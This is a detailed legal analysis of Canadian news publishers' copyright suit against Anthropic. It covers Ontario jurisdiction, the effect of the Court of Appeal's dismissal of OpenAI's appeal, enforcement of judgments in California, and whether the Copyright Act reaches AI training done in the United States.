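An Ontario judge may consider whether a plaintiff would lose a legal advantage by having to sue elsewhere. The most important advantage the publishers could lose is in the law on copying without permission. Stephens thinks this difference in law is why OpenAI wanted an American court.

Any kind of use can qualify as fair use under American law. A judge weighs the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Canadian fair dealing first requires that the use serve a purpose listed in the Copyright Act: research, private study, education, parody, satire, criticism, review or news reporting. The use must then also be fair.

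The first step is easier to pass than the list suggests. Osman explains that the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *CCH v. Law Society* gave "research" a large and liberal meaning that includes lawyers working for profit. An AI company can argue that training is also research, or that it serves its users' research. At the second step, the judge considers the purpose, character and amount of the copying, the alternatives to it, the nature of the work and the effect on it. Copying millions of articles to build a commercial product seems unfair on several of these factors. But *CCH* also held that a copyright owner cannot make copying unfair simply by offering a licence for it, which weakens the publishers' natural complaint that the company could have licensed their articles.

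In July 2026, Geist (2026) argued that Canadian law already offers a way to analyse whether AI training is fair dealing, though no Canadian court had yet ruled on the question. In April, the House of Commons heritage committee had recommended requiring prior consent for the use of copyrighted works in AI training. Geist objects that this would override fair dealing. If he is right, Anthropic would have a serious but untested defence in Ontario as well.

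American law is friendlier to AI companies, but it is not settled either. The US government sided with OpenAI against the New York Times in September 2026 (AFP, *U.S. government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*, 2026). A federal appeals court ruled against a defunct legal research startup, but said this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). On 4 December another appeals court revived a suit against OpenAI by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet (Patton, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The *Bartz* ruling is also a weaker precedent for retrieval than for training, because an answer that repeats this morning's story can replace a visit to the newspaper in a way that a trained model does not replace a novel.

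Moving the case to a US court might also reduce the damages the publishers can recover. In Canada, they can claim statutory damages without registering their articles. In the United States, owners of foreign works can sue without registration, but they generally cannot get statutory damages or legal fees unless they registered in time. For an archive of several million articles, that could matter more than the difference between the two countries' copyright exceptions. The publishers would benefit from American procedure, though, which usually allows lawyers to question more of the other side's employees before trial.

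### What an Ontario judgment would be worth

Wolanski and Taillieu note that the judge had no evidence that an Ontario judgment against OpenAI would be unenforceable. Anthropic could file such evidence, because most of its assets are in the United States and the publishers would need an American court's help to reach them.

For money, they would probably get it. California has a statute under which its courts recognise most final foreign judgments for a sum of money without hearing the case again. Anthropic could resist on a few grounds:

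- **Jurisdiction.** A Californian judge must refuse recognition if the Ontario court had no personal jurisdiction, and would probably check this against American standards. But if Anthropic lost its objection in Ontario and then defended the case on the merits, the judge might well treat it as having accepted that court's power.
- **Penalties.** The statute does not cover fines or penalties. Anthropic could say that a very large award of statutory damages, which needs no proof of loss, is a penalty in all but name.
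- **Public policy.** Anthropic could argue that an American court should not enforce a judgment against conduct that US law treats as fair use.

The federal appeals court for California rejected the public policy argument in 2022 in *de Fontbrune v. Wofsy*, which concerned a French judgment over photographs of Picasso's works. It did so largely because it doubted that the copying would have been fair use. Anthropic's argument would be stronger than that one because an American court has already ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. The argument would be weaker against an award for retrieval or breach of contract, so the publishers have a reason to ask the Ontario judge for separate damages on each claim.

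An injunction would be much harder to enforce, because the California statute covers only money judgments. After the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the worldwide order against Google in *Equustek*, a federal judge in California granted Google's request to bar Equustek from enforcing it in the United States. A US court could also bar enforcement of an Ontario order to remove Canadian articles from Claude's training data.

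Besides seeking to collect in California, the publishers could try to collect in Canada, from money Anthropic's Canadian customers owe it and from any property it acquires there, such as a data centre. A company that wants to keep selling in Canada also has good reason to obey a Canadian court.

### The factors applied to Anthropic

| Factor | In favour of California | In favour of Ontario | Likely view |
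|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses and documents | Engineers, crawler logs, training records | Publishers' staff, server logs, ownership and financial records | Slightly California |
| Governing law | Little, unless the publishers add American claims | Canadian copyright law; Ontario law on contract and enrichment | Ontario |
| Parallel cases | Suits over Claude by authors, music publishers and Reddit | The same publishers' action against OpenAI | Ontario |
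| Conflicting judgments | American rulings on fair use and Claude | Possible rulings in the OpenAI action on ownership and website terms | Slightly Ontario |
| Loss of legal advantage | Fair use, which benefits Anthropic | Narrower exception; statutory damages without US registration | Ontario |
| Enforcement | A local judgment would reach Anthropic's main assets directly | An Ontario judgment would reach its assets in Canada | California |

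Anthropic would very probably lose this motion. The two factors in its favour are practical problems, and judges can often deal with them through video testimony, electronic documents or a second proceeding to collect the money. Evidence from a California lawyer on fair use and public policy would improve on what OpenAI filed about enforcement, but would not by itself show that California is clearly more appropriate.

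The publishers could weaken their position by collecting evidence carelessly. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms required disputes to be heard in San Francisco courts. If a newspaper opened a Claude account to test whether the answers repeated its articles, Anthropic might argue that the newspaper had agreed to sue there. Canadian courts normally enforce such a clause against a plaintiff who accepted it unless the plaintiff shows strong cause not to, which reverses the usual burden. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hold a Facebook user to a similar clause in *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), but she was a consumer with a privacy claim, and a national newspaper would get less sympathy. The clause probably doesn't cover a complaint about scraping that began before anyone opened the account, but the publishers' lawyers would still do well to find out who in their newsrooms has signed up for Claude,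 and on what terms.

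## The OpenAI appeal and how far it binds a judge hearing Anthropic's case

Before November 2026, only one trial judge had rejected OpenAI's objections, and Anthropic could hope that another judge would disagree with her. On 13 November, the Court of Appeal for Ontario dismissed OpenAI's appeal. Superior Court judges must follow that court's rulings on the law, so what Anthropic can still argue now depends largely on why the appeal failed.

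### The appeal and its outcome

*Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute*, the law firm RBS's summary of the motion judge's ruling, says the OpenAI companies that lost the motion appealed. The Canadian Press reported the appeal's dismissal without giving OpenAI's grounds, the hearing date or the court's reasoning.

The best clue to the grounds of OpenAI's appeal is its argument to the motion judge that it did no business in Ontario and had done its training and crawling elsewhere. Its lawyers may also have used the criticisms that Sookman published before the appeal was decided. But lawyers often drop their weaker points on appeal, so these arguments are not a reliable guide to what the Court of Appeal had to consider.

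The decision's citation is 2026 ONCA 814, and Justice B.W. Miller wrote the reasons, according to Sookman. The reasons are public, and Anthropic's lawyers will mainly want to know how they address two questions: whether a company can carry on business in Ontario without a physical presence there, and where copying takes place when a crawler in one country saves an article from another. The outcome alone doesn't settle either question, because the court could have dismissed the appeal without deciding them.

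### What the dismissal decides

A party appeals a judge's order, not her reasons, so the appeal fails if the order is right, even if the appeal judges would have made it for different reasons. The motion judge found three connecting factors (business in Ontario, infringement there and a contract made there), and any one is enough. The Court of Appeal could therefore have disagreed with her on two of the three and still dismissed the appeal.

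How closely appeal judges check a ruling also depends on the kind of question. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Housen v. Nikolaisen* (2002), they decide questions of law for themselves but overturn a finding of fact only for an obvious error that affected the result. Whether a purely virtual presence can ever count as carrying on business is a question of law, so the appeal judges owed the motion judge's view no deference. Whether OpenAI had customers in Ontario is a question of fact. Whether those customers and its other activities amounted to carrying on business is a mixed question of fact and law, on which appeal judges usually defer unless they can isolate a legal mistake.

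Appeal courts also defer to motion judges on *forum non conveniens*, because it is a matter of discretion. If the Court of Appeal upheld that part of the ruling, it may have decided only that the motion judge weighed the factors reasonably. That would help the publishers less than a ruling that Ontario must always keep a case like this one.

The appeal was only about whether the case could go ahead in Ontario. It did not establish that OpenAI copied any article unlawfully, that its copying was unfair, or that it owes the publishers money. Cassels' *A Year in Canadian Copyright Law* (2026) notes that the motion judge had also left the Copyright Act's territorial reach to be decided with the merits.

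### How precedent works in Ontario

Before 13 November, a judge hearing Anthropic's objection would have had to consider a ruling by a colleague on the same court. The Supreme Court explained how much weight such rulings carry in *R. v. Sullivan* (2022), a criminal case about extreme intoxication. It held that superior court judges should follow earlier decisions of their own court in the same province unless one of three exceptions applies:

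- Later appellate decisions have undermined the earlier judge's reasoning.
- The earlier judge overlooked a binding decision or a statute that would have changed the result.
- The earlier judge did not have the chance to consider the question fully, for instance because it was urgent.

Anthropic could have made a respectable argument under the exception for overlooked law, because the motion judge had not mentioned *Chevron* or *H.M.B. Holdings*, the Supreme Court decisions on physical presence. But Anthropic would have had to show that those decisions would have changed the result, and they were not relevant to her findings about infringement and contract. The exception for urgent rulings would not have helped, since she heard full argument and took about eight weeks to decide.

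A trial judge must normally follow a Court of Appeal ruling, even if the judge thinks that court misread the law. The Supreme Court has recognised narrow exceptions, mostly in constitutional cases, for a new legal issue or for new evidence that fundamentally changes the debate. A better argument about an issue already decided does not qualify. Anthropic would have to take that argument to the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. The Court of Appeal usually convenes five judges when a party asks it to overrule one of its own decisions.

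The legal rule on which the appeal judges based their decision binds a trial judge. If they gave two independent reasons for the result, both usually bind. A remark they did not need for the result may persuade a trial judge but does not bind her. The table shows how the decision's effect on Anthropic's case depends on which connecting factor the Court of Appeal relied on. More than one row may apply.

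| Basis for the dismissal | What a judge hearing Anthropic's case would have to accept | What Anthropic could still argue |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on business | Online trade like OpenAI's can be enough without an office | The company sued has few or no dealings with Ontario |
| Infringement in Ontario | The links the court accepted can place an infringement there at this stage | Its own crawling, models and answers lack those links |
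| Contract made in Ontario | Website terms can arguably bind a company that crawls the site | Nobody responsible for its crawlers knew of the terms |

A dismissal of OpenAI's appeal on the ground that it carries on business in Ontario would hurt Anthropic most, because Anthropic plainly sells Claude to Canadians and could dispute little beyond the scale of those sales in Ontario and which company makes them. A dismissal based only on the contract would hurt it least, because whether a contract exists depends on what Anthropic knew about each publisher's terms. In that case, the motion judge's findings on business and infringement would still have only the authority of a trial judge's rulings, and Anthropic could argue that she had overlooked binding law. The Court of Appeal might also criticise one of those findings while dismissing the appeal, which would help Anthropic.

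The Ontario Court of Appeal's ruling binds only Ontario courts. The Federal Court and a British Columbia judge hearing MacKinnon's proposed class action against Anthropic may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. If the Ontario Court of Appeal held that sending an article out of Canada can amount to copying it in Canada, Ontario judges must apply that rule even though the Federal Court of Appeal took a different view in *Sirius*. Whether a claim survives could then depend on which court the copyright owner chooses.

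### What Anthropic can contest because it was not a party

Precedent settles questions of law for everyone in the province, but not facts about a company that was not in the case. A separate rule, issue estoppel, stops a party from relitigating a point that a court has already decided against it. The rule generally requires the same parties or people closely connected to them, and Anthropic is a competitor of OpenAI that had no chance to question the publishers' witnesses.

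The publishers therefore cannot prove that Anthropic advertised in Ontario by pointing to a finding that OpenAI did, and they cannot hold Anthropic to anything OpenAI conceded about where the publishers hosted their websites. The motion judge also made few firm findings of fact that they could rely on against Anthropic, because she mostly asked whether they had a good arguable case.

Anthropic's lawyers can try to distinguish the appeal ruling by showing that a factual difference matters under the rule the court applied. A difference in how Claude and ChatGPT generate text would probably not affect any of the connecting factors. It would matter a great deal if the company the publishers sued had neither run a crawler nor signed a contract with anyone in Ontario.

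### Arguments Anthropic has probably lost

Anthropic can no longer expect an Ontario judge to dismiss the claim just because its head office, engineers and data centres are in the United States. Six OpenAI companies in the same position lost at first instance and on appeal. Whichever connecting factor the Court of Appeal relied on, it must have accepted that a foreign AI company can have a sufficient link to Ontario without being based there.

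Arguing that parent companies are always beyond the court's reach would probably fail as well. The motion judge kept the operating companies' parents in the OpenAI case. If the parents argued on appeal that owning a subsidiary is not enough, the dismissal of the appeal means they lost that argument on the evidence in their case. An Anthropic parent would need evidence that its own role was different, such as an agreement showing that it provided no services and held no data. That would be a better argument than the general point that companies are legally separate, which OpenAI could have made too.

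Anthropic also has little chance of success in arguing that the Superior Court's subject-matter jurisdiction extends no further than the Copyright Act does. If OpenAI repeated that argument on appeal, the Court of Appeal has rejected it, and if OpenAI dropped it, the motion judge's ruling still stands. None of the *Sullivan* exceptions obviously applies to that ruling, which has a conventional basis in the court's general power to hear claims.

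### Arguments that depend on Anthropic's own facts

Anthropic can still contest every factual link between each company in the case and Ontario, including sales, crawling, copies of its models and notice of the publishers' terms. But the publishers need only one of the three connecting factors, so Anthropic has to defeat them all. If it had an even chance on each, and the three were independent, it would succeed one time in eight. In practice its chances vary by factor. Unless the publishers have sued the wrong company, its chances on carrying on business are poor, which lowers its overall odds.

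Factual arguments are therefore more likely to remove one or two companies from the case than to end it. Removing a company could still help Anthropic, because that company would not have to hand over documents as a party and a judgment would not be directly enforceable against its assets.

Anthropic could also still argue, on new evidence, that California is clearly more appropriate, even though OpenAI lost on that question. For example, if the same four publishers sued Anthropic in California over the same articles, a judge would have to weigh a truly parallel American case, which OpenAI could not point to. Nothing suggests that the publishers plan to sue there.

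### Legal arguments that remain open

Two of the legal objections Anthropic might raise are that carrying on business requires a physical presence and that copying happens only where the new copy is. These objections are open to Anthropic only if the Court of Appeal did not resolve them.

The publishers might cite *Munchkin v. Angelcare*, a 2024 patent decision, on the question of physical presence. In that case, the Federal Court of Appeal rejected an American parent company's argument that it could not be liable for infringement in Canada because it had no offices or employees there. According to an article in the National Law Review, that decision and the OpenAI ruling are part of a consistent trend in which companies cannot avoid Canadian liability by organising their business abroad when the effects are felt in Canada.

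The comparison is weaker than the article suggests. The judges in *Munchkin* decided whether the parent had infringed a patent, not whether an Ontario court had power over it. The Federal Court also sits for the whole country, so the patent owner did not need a link to a particular province. *Munchkin* would help the publishers answer a claim that foreign companies are beyond Canadian intellectual property law altogether, but it would not help them show that a company with only a website and online customers is present in Ontario.

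Anthropic can also argue pre-emption, meaning that the Copyright Act displaces the publishers' contract and unjust enrichment claims. OpenAI made this argument on its jurisdiction motion, but the judge held that it was irrelevant to her power to hear the claims. Sookman notes that OpenAI can raise it again later.

Anthropic could argue that Parliament has decided which uses of an article need the owner's permission, and that a publisher should not be able to reverse that decision by posting terms on its website. If fair dealing allowed Anthropic to copy an article for research, a contract forbidding the same copying would take that freedom away. The publishers can reply that people often agree not to do things the law would otherwise allow. The American copyright statute expressly displaces some state-law claims that duplicate copyright, but the Canadian Act has no equally broad clause, so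 Anthropic would probably have to show a real conflict between the Act and the contract. It would have more success against the unjust enrichment claim if that claim only restated the copyright complaint.

Pre-emption would not remove Anthropic from the Ontario court's jurisdiction. Neither would the argument that the Copyright Act does not apply to training done abroad, which the Federal Court has now accepted in Meta's case.

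### Whether OpenAI can go to the Supreme Court

OpenAI needs leave to appeal further. The Supreme Court Act gives it 60 days from the judgment to apply, until Tuesday 12 January 2027, and a judge can extend the time in special circumstances. It is unclear whether OpenAI has applied. The Canadian Press did not mention an application when it reported the dismissal, but it published that report the same day, so the omission is weak evidence of whether OpenAI applied later.

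The Supreme Court grants leave to appeal if the case raises a question important enough for it to decide, usually because the question matters to the public well beyond the parties. An error by the Court of Appeal is not enough by itself. A panel of three judges normally decides the application from written arguments and gives no reasons. In most recent years the Court has accepted fewer than one application in ten.

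OpenAI's application to the Supreme Court would be stronger than most. The Court left the question of online trade open in 2012 and has still not answered it, and The Canadian Press describes the claim as the first Canadian case about training generative AI on copyrighted content. A conflict between the Court of Appeal and the federal courts over where copying takes place would strengthen the application considerably.

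On the other hand, the ruling is preliminary and the evidence is incomplete, so the Supreme Court might prefer to wait for a case with a full trial record. It also restated the jurisdiction test as recently as 2025, in *Sinclair*. OpenAI's chances are probably better than the average applicant's, but the Court is still more likely to refuse leave to appeal than to grant it. A refusal would leave the Court of Appeal's ruling binding in Ontario, but it would not mean that the Supreme Court agreed with it.

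The Supreme Court could also change the law in *NHK Spring v. Cheung*, the hard-drive case it has already agreed to hear. A ruling there on where a wrong takes place would override anything inconsistent in the OpenAI appeal. If the manufacturers lose even though they made no sales in Canada, Anthropic, which does sell to Canadians, will find it harder to contest jurisdiction. If the manufacturers win, the publishers can argue that Anthropic's sales set its case apart.

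### Whether Anthropic's case would wait

An application for leave to appeal to the Supreme Court does not automatically pause even OpenAI's own case. OpenAI would have to ask for a stay, and Anthropic, which is not a party to that application, would have to make its own request to the Superior Court judge managing its case. Meanwhile, the Court of Appeal's ruling binds that judge even if OpenAI has applied for leave.

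The judge would have little reason to stop the case just because OpenAI had applied for leave to appeal. If OpenAI filed in January 2027, the Supreme Court would probably decide on leave by the summer. Anthropic's objection would be heard at about the same time if it moved at the pace of OpenAI's. The two sides could exchange evidence in the meantime, then adjust their arguments to the result.

If the Supreme Court granted leave, its judgment might not come until well into 2028, and Anthropic would have a stronger case for waiting. The judge would have to weigh the cost of a hearing that the Supreme Court might make pointless against the harm a long delay would do to publishers who say the copying continues. She could also hear the motion on schedule and leave the losing side to appeal. Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court for permission to intervene in OpenAI's appeal, which would let it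 argue about the law without becoming a party.

Anthropic also has to avoid giving up an objection that might later succeed. If it defended the claim on its merits in 2027 without preserving its objection, and OpenAI persuaded the Supreme Court in 2028 that online sales are not enough, Anthropic could no longer contest personal jurisdiction, because it would already have attorned (accepted the court's jurisdiction). So it has reason to object even on a point that an Ontario judge must decide against it. It would be cheaper to agree in writing with the publishers, with the judge's approval, that Anthropic could defend the claim for now and still rely on a later Supreme Court ruling. The publishers might accept that in return for starting the exchange of documents earlier.

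## Whether Canadian copyright law reaches training done abroad

If Anthropic loses its objection to jurisdiction, it can still argue that the Copyright Act does not cover copying and training done in the United States. Meta has just won in the Federal Court with that argument.

The answer could change the damages by billions of dollars. For commercial infringement, the Act sets statutory damages at $500 to $20,000 per work, and one award covers every infringement of that work in the case. The total depends on how many works Anthropic infringed in Canada. If training counts, that could be most of the 7.45 million works that the four publishers said they owned or licensed when they sued OpenAI. At $500 each, 7.45 million works would bring about $3.7 billion, although a judge can sometimes go below the minimum if the total is grossly out of proportion. If only Claude's answers to Canadian readers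 count, and the publishers find 10,000 of their articles in those answers, the maximum would be $200 million.

### A court can hear a claim that the Act does not cover

The motion judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to recast this argument as an objection to subject-matter jurisdiction. Cassels reports that she held the court had inherent jurisdiction, meaning power that does not come from a statute. According to Wolanski and Taillieu, she found nothing in the Copyright Act that takes that power away. The Act gives the Federal Court jurisdiction over copyright claims alongside the provincial courts, which implies that the provincial courts already have it.

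Her conclusion is sound, because judges regularly hear claims that turn out to fall outside a statute. If a company sues over a logo too simple to qualify for copyright, the judge hears the case and dismisses it.

Sookman points out that the judge did not address one step in OpenAI's argument, the claim that the Supreme Court's test for internet transmissions limits a court's subject-matter jurisdiction. The omission probably makes no difference, because the Supreme Court used that test to decide which transmissions the Act covers, not which courts may hear a copyright case.

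The publishers have more to lose from a ruling on the merits than from one on jurisdiction. When a court dismisses a claim for lack of jurisdiction, the plaintiff can usually bring the same claim elsewhere. A ruling that the Canadian Act does not cover Claude's training would end the Canadian copyright claim about it. The publishers could then sue in California under American copyright law, which also protects Canadian articles, but they would have to sue within three years, which many American courts count from when the plaintiff discovered the infringement or should have. If the Canadian ruling came in 2028 or later, they might be unable to sue in either country over Claude's early training.

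The publishers' lawyers could ask Anthropic to agree to suspend the American time limit. They could also file a second suit in California to protect their position, but that would strengthen Anthropic's argument that the whole dispute should be heard there.

### Why the Act usually stops at the border

Parliament can pass laws that apply to conduct in other countries, but courts presume that it did not mean to unless the statute clearly shows otherwise. Nothing in the Copyright Act expressly extends the reproduction right to copies made abroad.

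The presumption fits how copyright works internationally. Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, a Toronto newspaper has American copyright in the United States and Canadian copyright in Canada. If both countries' laws applied to a copy made in Virginia, a company could obey American law and still owe damages in Toronto for the same act. Internet transmissions are harder to place because part of the act happens in each country, which is why the Supreme Court of Canada allowed Canadian law to cover some of them.

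Parliament also dealt expressly with imported copies. Suppose a printer in Michigan makes unauthorised copies of a Canadian novel and a dealer ships them to Windsor to sell. The printing is outside the Act, but the dealer infringes Canadian copyright if it knew, or should have known, that the copies would have infringed copyright had the printer made them in Canada.

The publishers could try the same reasoning on a model, which might get them around the geographical defence, though the argument is untested. If Claude contains copies of their articles and Anthropic brings Claude to a Canadian data centre for commercial use, they could call that importing copies made abroad. They would first have to show that a model contains copies at all, and European courts have disagreed about this. In November 2025, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image generator's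 model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. The publishers would also need to persuade a judge that sending a file to a server counts as importing a copy.

### Clare v. Meta

The Federal Court case began on 14 April 2025, when a group of authors proposed a class action against Meta Platforms for copyright infringement over the copying and training behind Llama, its family of AI models. Canadian Lawyer's docket summary, *Kerry Clare et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lists Kerry Clare, Stephen Burrows and Arianne Des Rochers as plaintiffs. According to Entangled Text, there were four plaintiffs by the time of the ruling.

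On 24 November 2026, Justice Gagné struck out the statement of claim against Meta, as Sookman notes. Meta succeeded by arguing that the copying and training had taken place in the United States. A judge may strike out a claim only if it is plain and obvious that it cannot succeed, so having the stronger argument on a debatable point would not have been enough.

The Federal Court's result is not surprising, because its judges must follow the Federal Court of Appeal. Sookman reads the appeal court's decision in *Sirius* to mean that a reproduction occurs only where the new copy is located. On that reading, an author's home in Canada, a Canadian publisher and lost Canadian sales are irrelevant.

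The same court had rejected a territorial objection in *Rosenstein v. Queen Productions* in January 2026, but on different facts. As Belmore Law's *Mamma Mia, Let the Claim Go* describes, the trustee of director Bruce Gowers' estate had sued over Queen music videos on YouTube. People in Canada can watch YouTube, but no Canadian user takes part in training a model in an American data centre.

According to Canadian Lawyer, the *Rosenstein* judge struck out the claims against the Sony companies because the trustee had not explained who had done what, when, where and how. The allegations about dealing in infringing copies also lacked detail, and the judge gave the trustee leave to amend them. It would therefore be risky for the publishers to allege only that Anthropic infringed copyright "in Canada". They need to identify particular answers, the passages repeated in each answer, and the Canadian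 readers who received it.

Whether the authors in *Clare* can repair their claim depends partly on whether the judge gave them leave to amend. Federal Court judges usually give it unless no amendment could cure the defect. More detail about training in the United States would not help them, but allegations about acts in Canada might. Meta has let people download Llama and run it on their own computers, so there are copies of the model in Canada. If those copies contain the authors' books, the authors could argue that somebody reproduced the books in Canada.

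Anthropic is safer on that point because it does not release Claude for download. The publishers would have to find a copy of Claude on a Canadian server run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners.

It is unclear whether the authors have appealed. If the ruling ended their case, they have 30 days, until 24 December 2026, to appeal to the Federal Court of Appeal. That court could overturn or narrow *Sirius*, but it normally follows its own earlier decisions.

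### Whether Clare conflicts with the OpenAI ruling

*Clare* does not contradict the motion judge's ruling, which left the Act's reach undecided, but the two courts' standards are closer than they sound. A good arguable case needs only some chance of success, and a judge strikes out a claim that has none. Suppose a plaintiff alleged only that a crawler had copied articles from a server in Toronto onto one in Virginia. On the motion judge's approach, it would be arguable that this infringed copyright in Ontario, but a Federal Court judge applying *Sirius* strictly could strike out the claim. The two courts may well disagree about crawling, but the facts in these cases were so different that the disagreement did not have to surface.

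The American litigation over Llama showed that Meta had downloaded many books from pirate libraries. An author whose book Meta obtained this way cannot allege that Meta visited a server in Toronto, broke terms of use or got around a paywall. The news publishers alleged all three against OpenAI, and also alleged that copies of its models were in a Toronto data centre and that users infringed copyright in the city. *Clare* is therefore easier to describe as a case about training alone than the publishers' case is.

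*Clare* would be persuasive but not binding on an Ontario judge. If the Court of Appeal for Ontario addressed the Act's reach in the OpenAI appeal, its reasons would take precedence. If it did not, an Ontario judge would probably accept *Clare* on training in the United States, where the presumption against foreign reach and *Sirius* support the same conclusion. She would have much less reason to extend it to the publishers' other allegations.

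### Which parts of the publishers' claim are exposed

The table shows the risk that the geographical defence alone poses to each part of the claim against Anthropic. A low-risk part may still fail for another reason.

| Part of the claim | Where the important act probably happened | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Data centres in the United States | High |
| Crawling | Publishers' servers in Canada or elsewhere, with new copies in the United States | High under *Sirius*; lower if Ontario judges also count the source |
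| Retrieval: fetching the article | A server in the United States | High |
| Answers that repeat articles | Sent from the United States to readers in Canada | Low |
| Circumvention | Depends on where the paywall or other control works | Moderate |
| Breach of website terms | Wherever the terms forbid it | Low |
| Unjust enrichment | Gain in California, loss in Canada | Low under the Act; moderate if American law governs |

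The training claim is the most vulnerable part of the publishers' case, and it covers the most works. The publishers could try to save it by describing crawling, training and selling Claude to Canadians as a single continuous activity with a strong connection to Canada. The motion judge took a similarly broad view when she looked for links to Ontario. That view is much less convincing as a reading of the Copyright Act, which makes each unauthorised reproduction a separate infringement, so a judge can ask where each copy was made.

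The publishers have a better case on Claude's answers. An answer that delivers four paragraphs of a Globe and Mail article to a reader in Halifax reaches Canada, and *Rosenstein* supports letting such a claim go ahead. The Act applies equally to answers read in Halifax and Toronto, although the reader's location can matter a good deal for personal jurisdiction. Once the court has jurisdiction, the publishers can use answers from across the country.

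For circumvention, a judge could apply the transmission test by analogy and ask where the crawler, the paywall and the publisher were.

A partial win for Anthropic would also limit what the court could order. A judge who found infringement only in Claude's answers could order Anthropic to stop repeating the publishers' articles to people in Canada, but would have little basis under the Copyright Act for ordering it to delete the articles from training data in the United States or to retrain the model.

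### Whether the Act displaces the contract and enrichment claims

The publishers can best guard against the defence that training happened abroad by relying on claims that do not depend on the Copyright Act. Anthropic would argue that the Act displaces those claims, a question the motion judge left open.

Canadian courts sometimes find that a statute has replaced judge-made law. In *Seneca College v. Bhadauria* (1981), a woman alleged that a college had refused to hire her because of her ethnic origin. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue for discrimination at common law because Ontario's Human Rights Code already had a detailed system for such complaints. Anthropic could argue that the Copyright Act also replaces judge-made law, since it sets out the owner's rights, the exceptions and the remedies.

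It could also rely on section 89, which provides that nobody is entitled to copyright except under an Act of Parliament. A publisher that used unjust enrichment to charge for copying the Act allows would in effect have a copyright that Parliament did not create.

American companies have succeeded with a similar argument at home. Sookman reports that in Ziff Davis' suit against OpenAI, Judge Stein held that American copyright law pre-empted the claim that OpenAI had been unjustly enriched by training on Ziff Davis' works. Stein relied on section 301 of the American statute, which has no Canadian equivalent, so the ruling is of limited use in Ontario.

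Anthropic's two arguments are also in some tension. To defeat the copyright claim, it would have to argue that the Canadian Act does not apply to training in the United States, yet its defence to the contract claim would require the Act to apply to that same training closely enough to displace the contract. If Parliament did not regulate foreign copying, it is hard to see why it would have meant to cancel private agreements about it. Anthropic could still make the displacement argument about copying in Canada, where the Act plainly applies.

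The geographical defence is therefore weakest against the contract claim. The publishers' terms could forbid visitors from using articles for AI training anywhere, and a company that accepted those terms in Toronto would break them by training in Virginia. The contract claim may be worth less than the copyright claim, though, because it does not carry statutory damages and Canadian courts make a company hand over its profits for a breach of contract only in exceptional cases. The publishers would normally have to prove what they lost, such as the licence fee Anthropic would have paid.

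The unjust enrichment claim depends more on where the events took place. MobileSyrup's *Canadian publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic* (2026) reports the publishers' claim that Anthropic raised significant capital without their consent. Because Anthropic raised that money as a company in San Francisco, it could argue that Californian law governs the claim, or that American fair use gives it a legal reason to keep the money. It could also deny that the publishers lost anything, since they could not charge for a use that American law allows without a licence.

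The publishers would answer, reasonably, that the claim is most closely connected with Ontario because Anthropic took Canadian articles from Canadian companies. But a judge who had just dismissed the training claim would probably be reluctant to award money for the same training on a different legal basis.

### When an Ontario judge could decide

On a motion to strike, Anthropic could not file evidence about where it trained Claude. Under Ontario's current rules, it could instead defend the claim and move for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case or an issue on written evidence without a trial. Anthropic could then file sworn evidence about its data centres.

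Anthropic would be asking the judge to decide the training claims and leave retrieval, contract and the other claims for trial. Ontario's Court of Appeal has told judges to grant this kind of partial summary judgment only rarely, because it can multiply costs and lead to inconsistent findings. The publishers would say that the same witnesses and records are relevant to crawling, training and answers. Anthropic's best response is that the location of training is a narrow question, and that a ruling on it would take most of the articles out of the case. If the judge refused, that question would probably wait for trial, and the publishers could use the years before trial to get documents about how Anthropic trained Claude.

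### MacKinnon v. Anthropic and the other Canadian suits

An earlier suit in British Columbia could make Anthropic take a position sooner on whether Canadian copyright law reaches training done abroad. James Bernard MacKinnon filed the proposed class action on 23 May 2025, alleging that Anthropic had used his and other people's copyrighted works to train its models without consent. It is unclear how Anthropic has responded in court, including whether it has argued that it trained Claude outside Canada.

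MacKinnon's case is more vulnerable to that argument than the publishers' case. It centres on training, and a book author has no website terms or breaking news on which to base other claims. A British Columbia judge does not have to follow *Clare*, but would have to consider a similar question before certifying the class action, because certification requires a claim that could succeed in law.

The publishers' lawyers will want to read anything Anthropic files there. Sworn testimony that Anthropic trained Claude in particular American data centres would support its defence in Ontario. If the evidence shows that Anthropic kept data or ran models in Canada, the publishers can look for the same records.

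Anthropic may also have a defence against MacKinnon that it lacks against the newspapers. Canadian authors may have accepted money for books covered by the *Bartz* settlement, and Anthropic could argue that they gave up their Canadian claims over those books.

MacKinnon brought four such actions within about four months, against Meta, Anthropic, Databricks and Nvidia, according to The Tyee's *JB MacKinnon Suing AI Giants* (2025). He filed the Meta suit on 16 April 2025, two days after the *Clare* action began. He also sued Facebook Canada and sought compensation for Canadian residents, including for lost licensing revenue, according to *Canadian author files class action against Meta* (Singh, 2025). A Canadian subsidiary can make it easier to establish jurisdiction, but suing one does not change where the training took place.

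The suits against Meta in British Columbia and Quebec continued after the Federal Court's ruling in *Clare*, and Meta made the same territorial argument at a hearing in October, Entangled Text reports. A decision made before a class action is certified normally binds only the people who brought the action, so MacKinnon and the plaintiff in Quebec's *Robillard v. Meta* can ask their own judges to reach a different conclusion.

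Merminod's *The rise of AI class actions in Canada* explains that British Columbia and Quebec are both popular places to bring class actions. Quebec shows why jurisdiction and the Copyright Act's reach are separate questions. Its courts can have jurisdiction over a foreign defendant because the plaintiff suffered injury in the province, which the Supreme Court refused to accept as a sufficient link for Ontario in *Van Breda*. A Quebec author could therefore establish jurisdiction more easily than the Toronto Star, but would still face the same Act and the same defence about American servers.

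Other cases may produce rulings on this question before the Anthropic suit reaches it. *McKenzie et al. v. Google LLC* (2026) is another class action by Canadian writers in the Federal Court, where Google can cite *Clare* as a decision of the same court. VerticalScope, a Toronto company that runs online forums, has sued OpenAI over scraping, according to BDP's *Scraping, Copyright, and AI Development*. The facts of that case are closer to the newspapers' because VerticalScope also publishes its content on websites.

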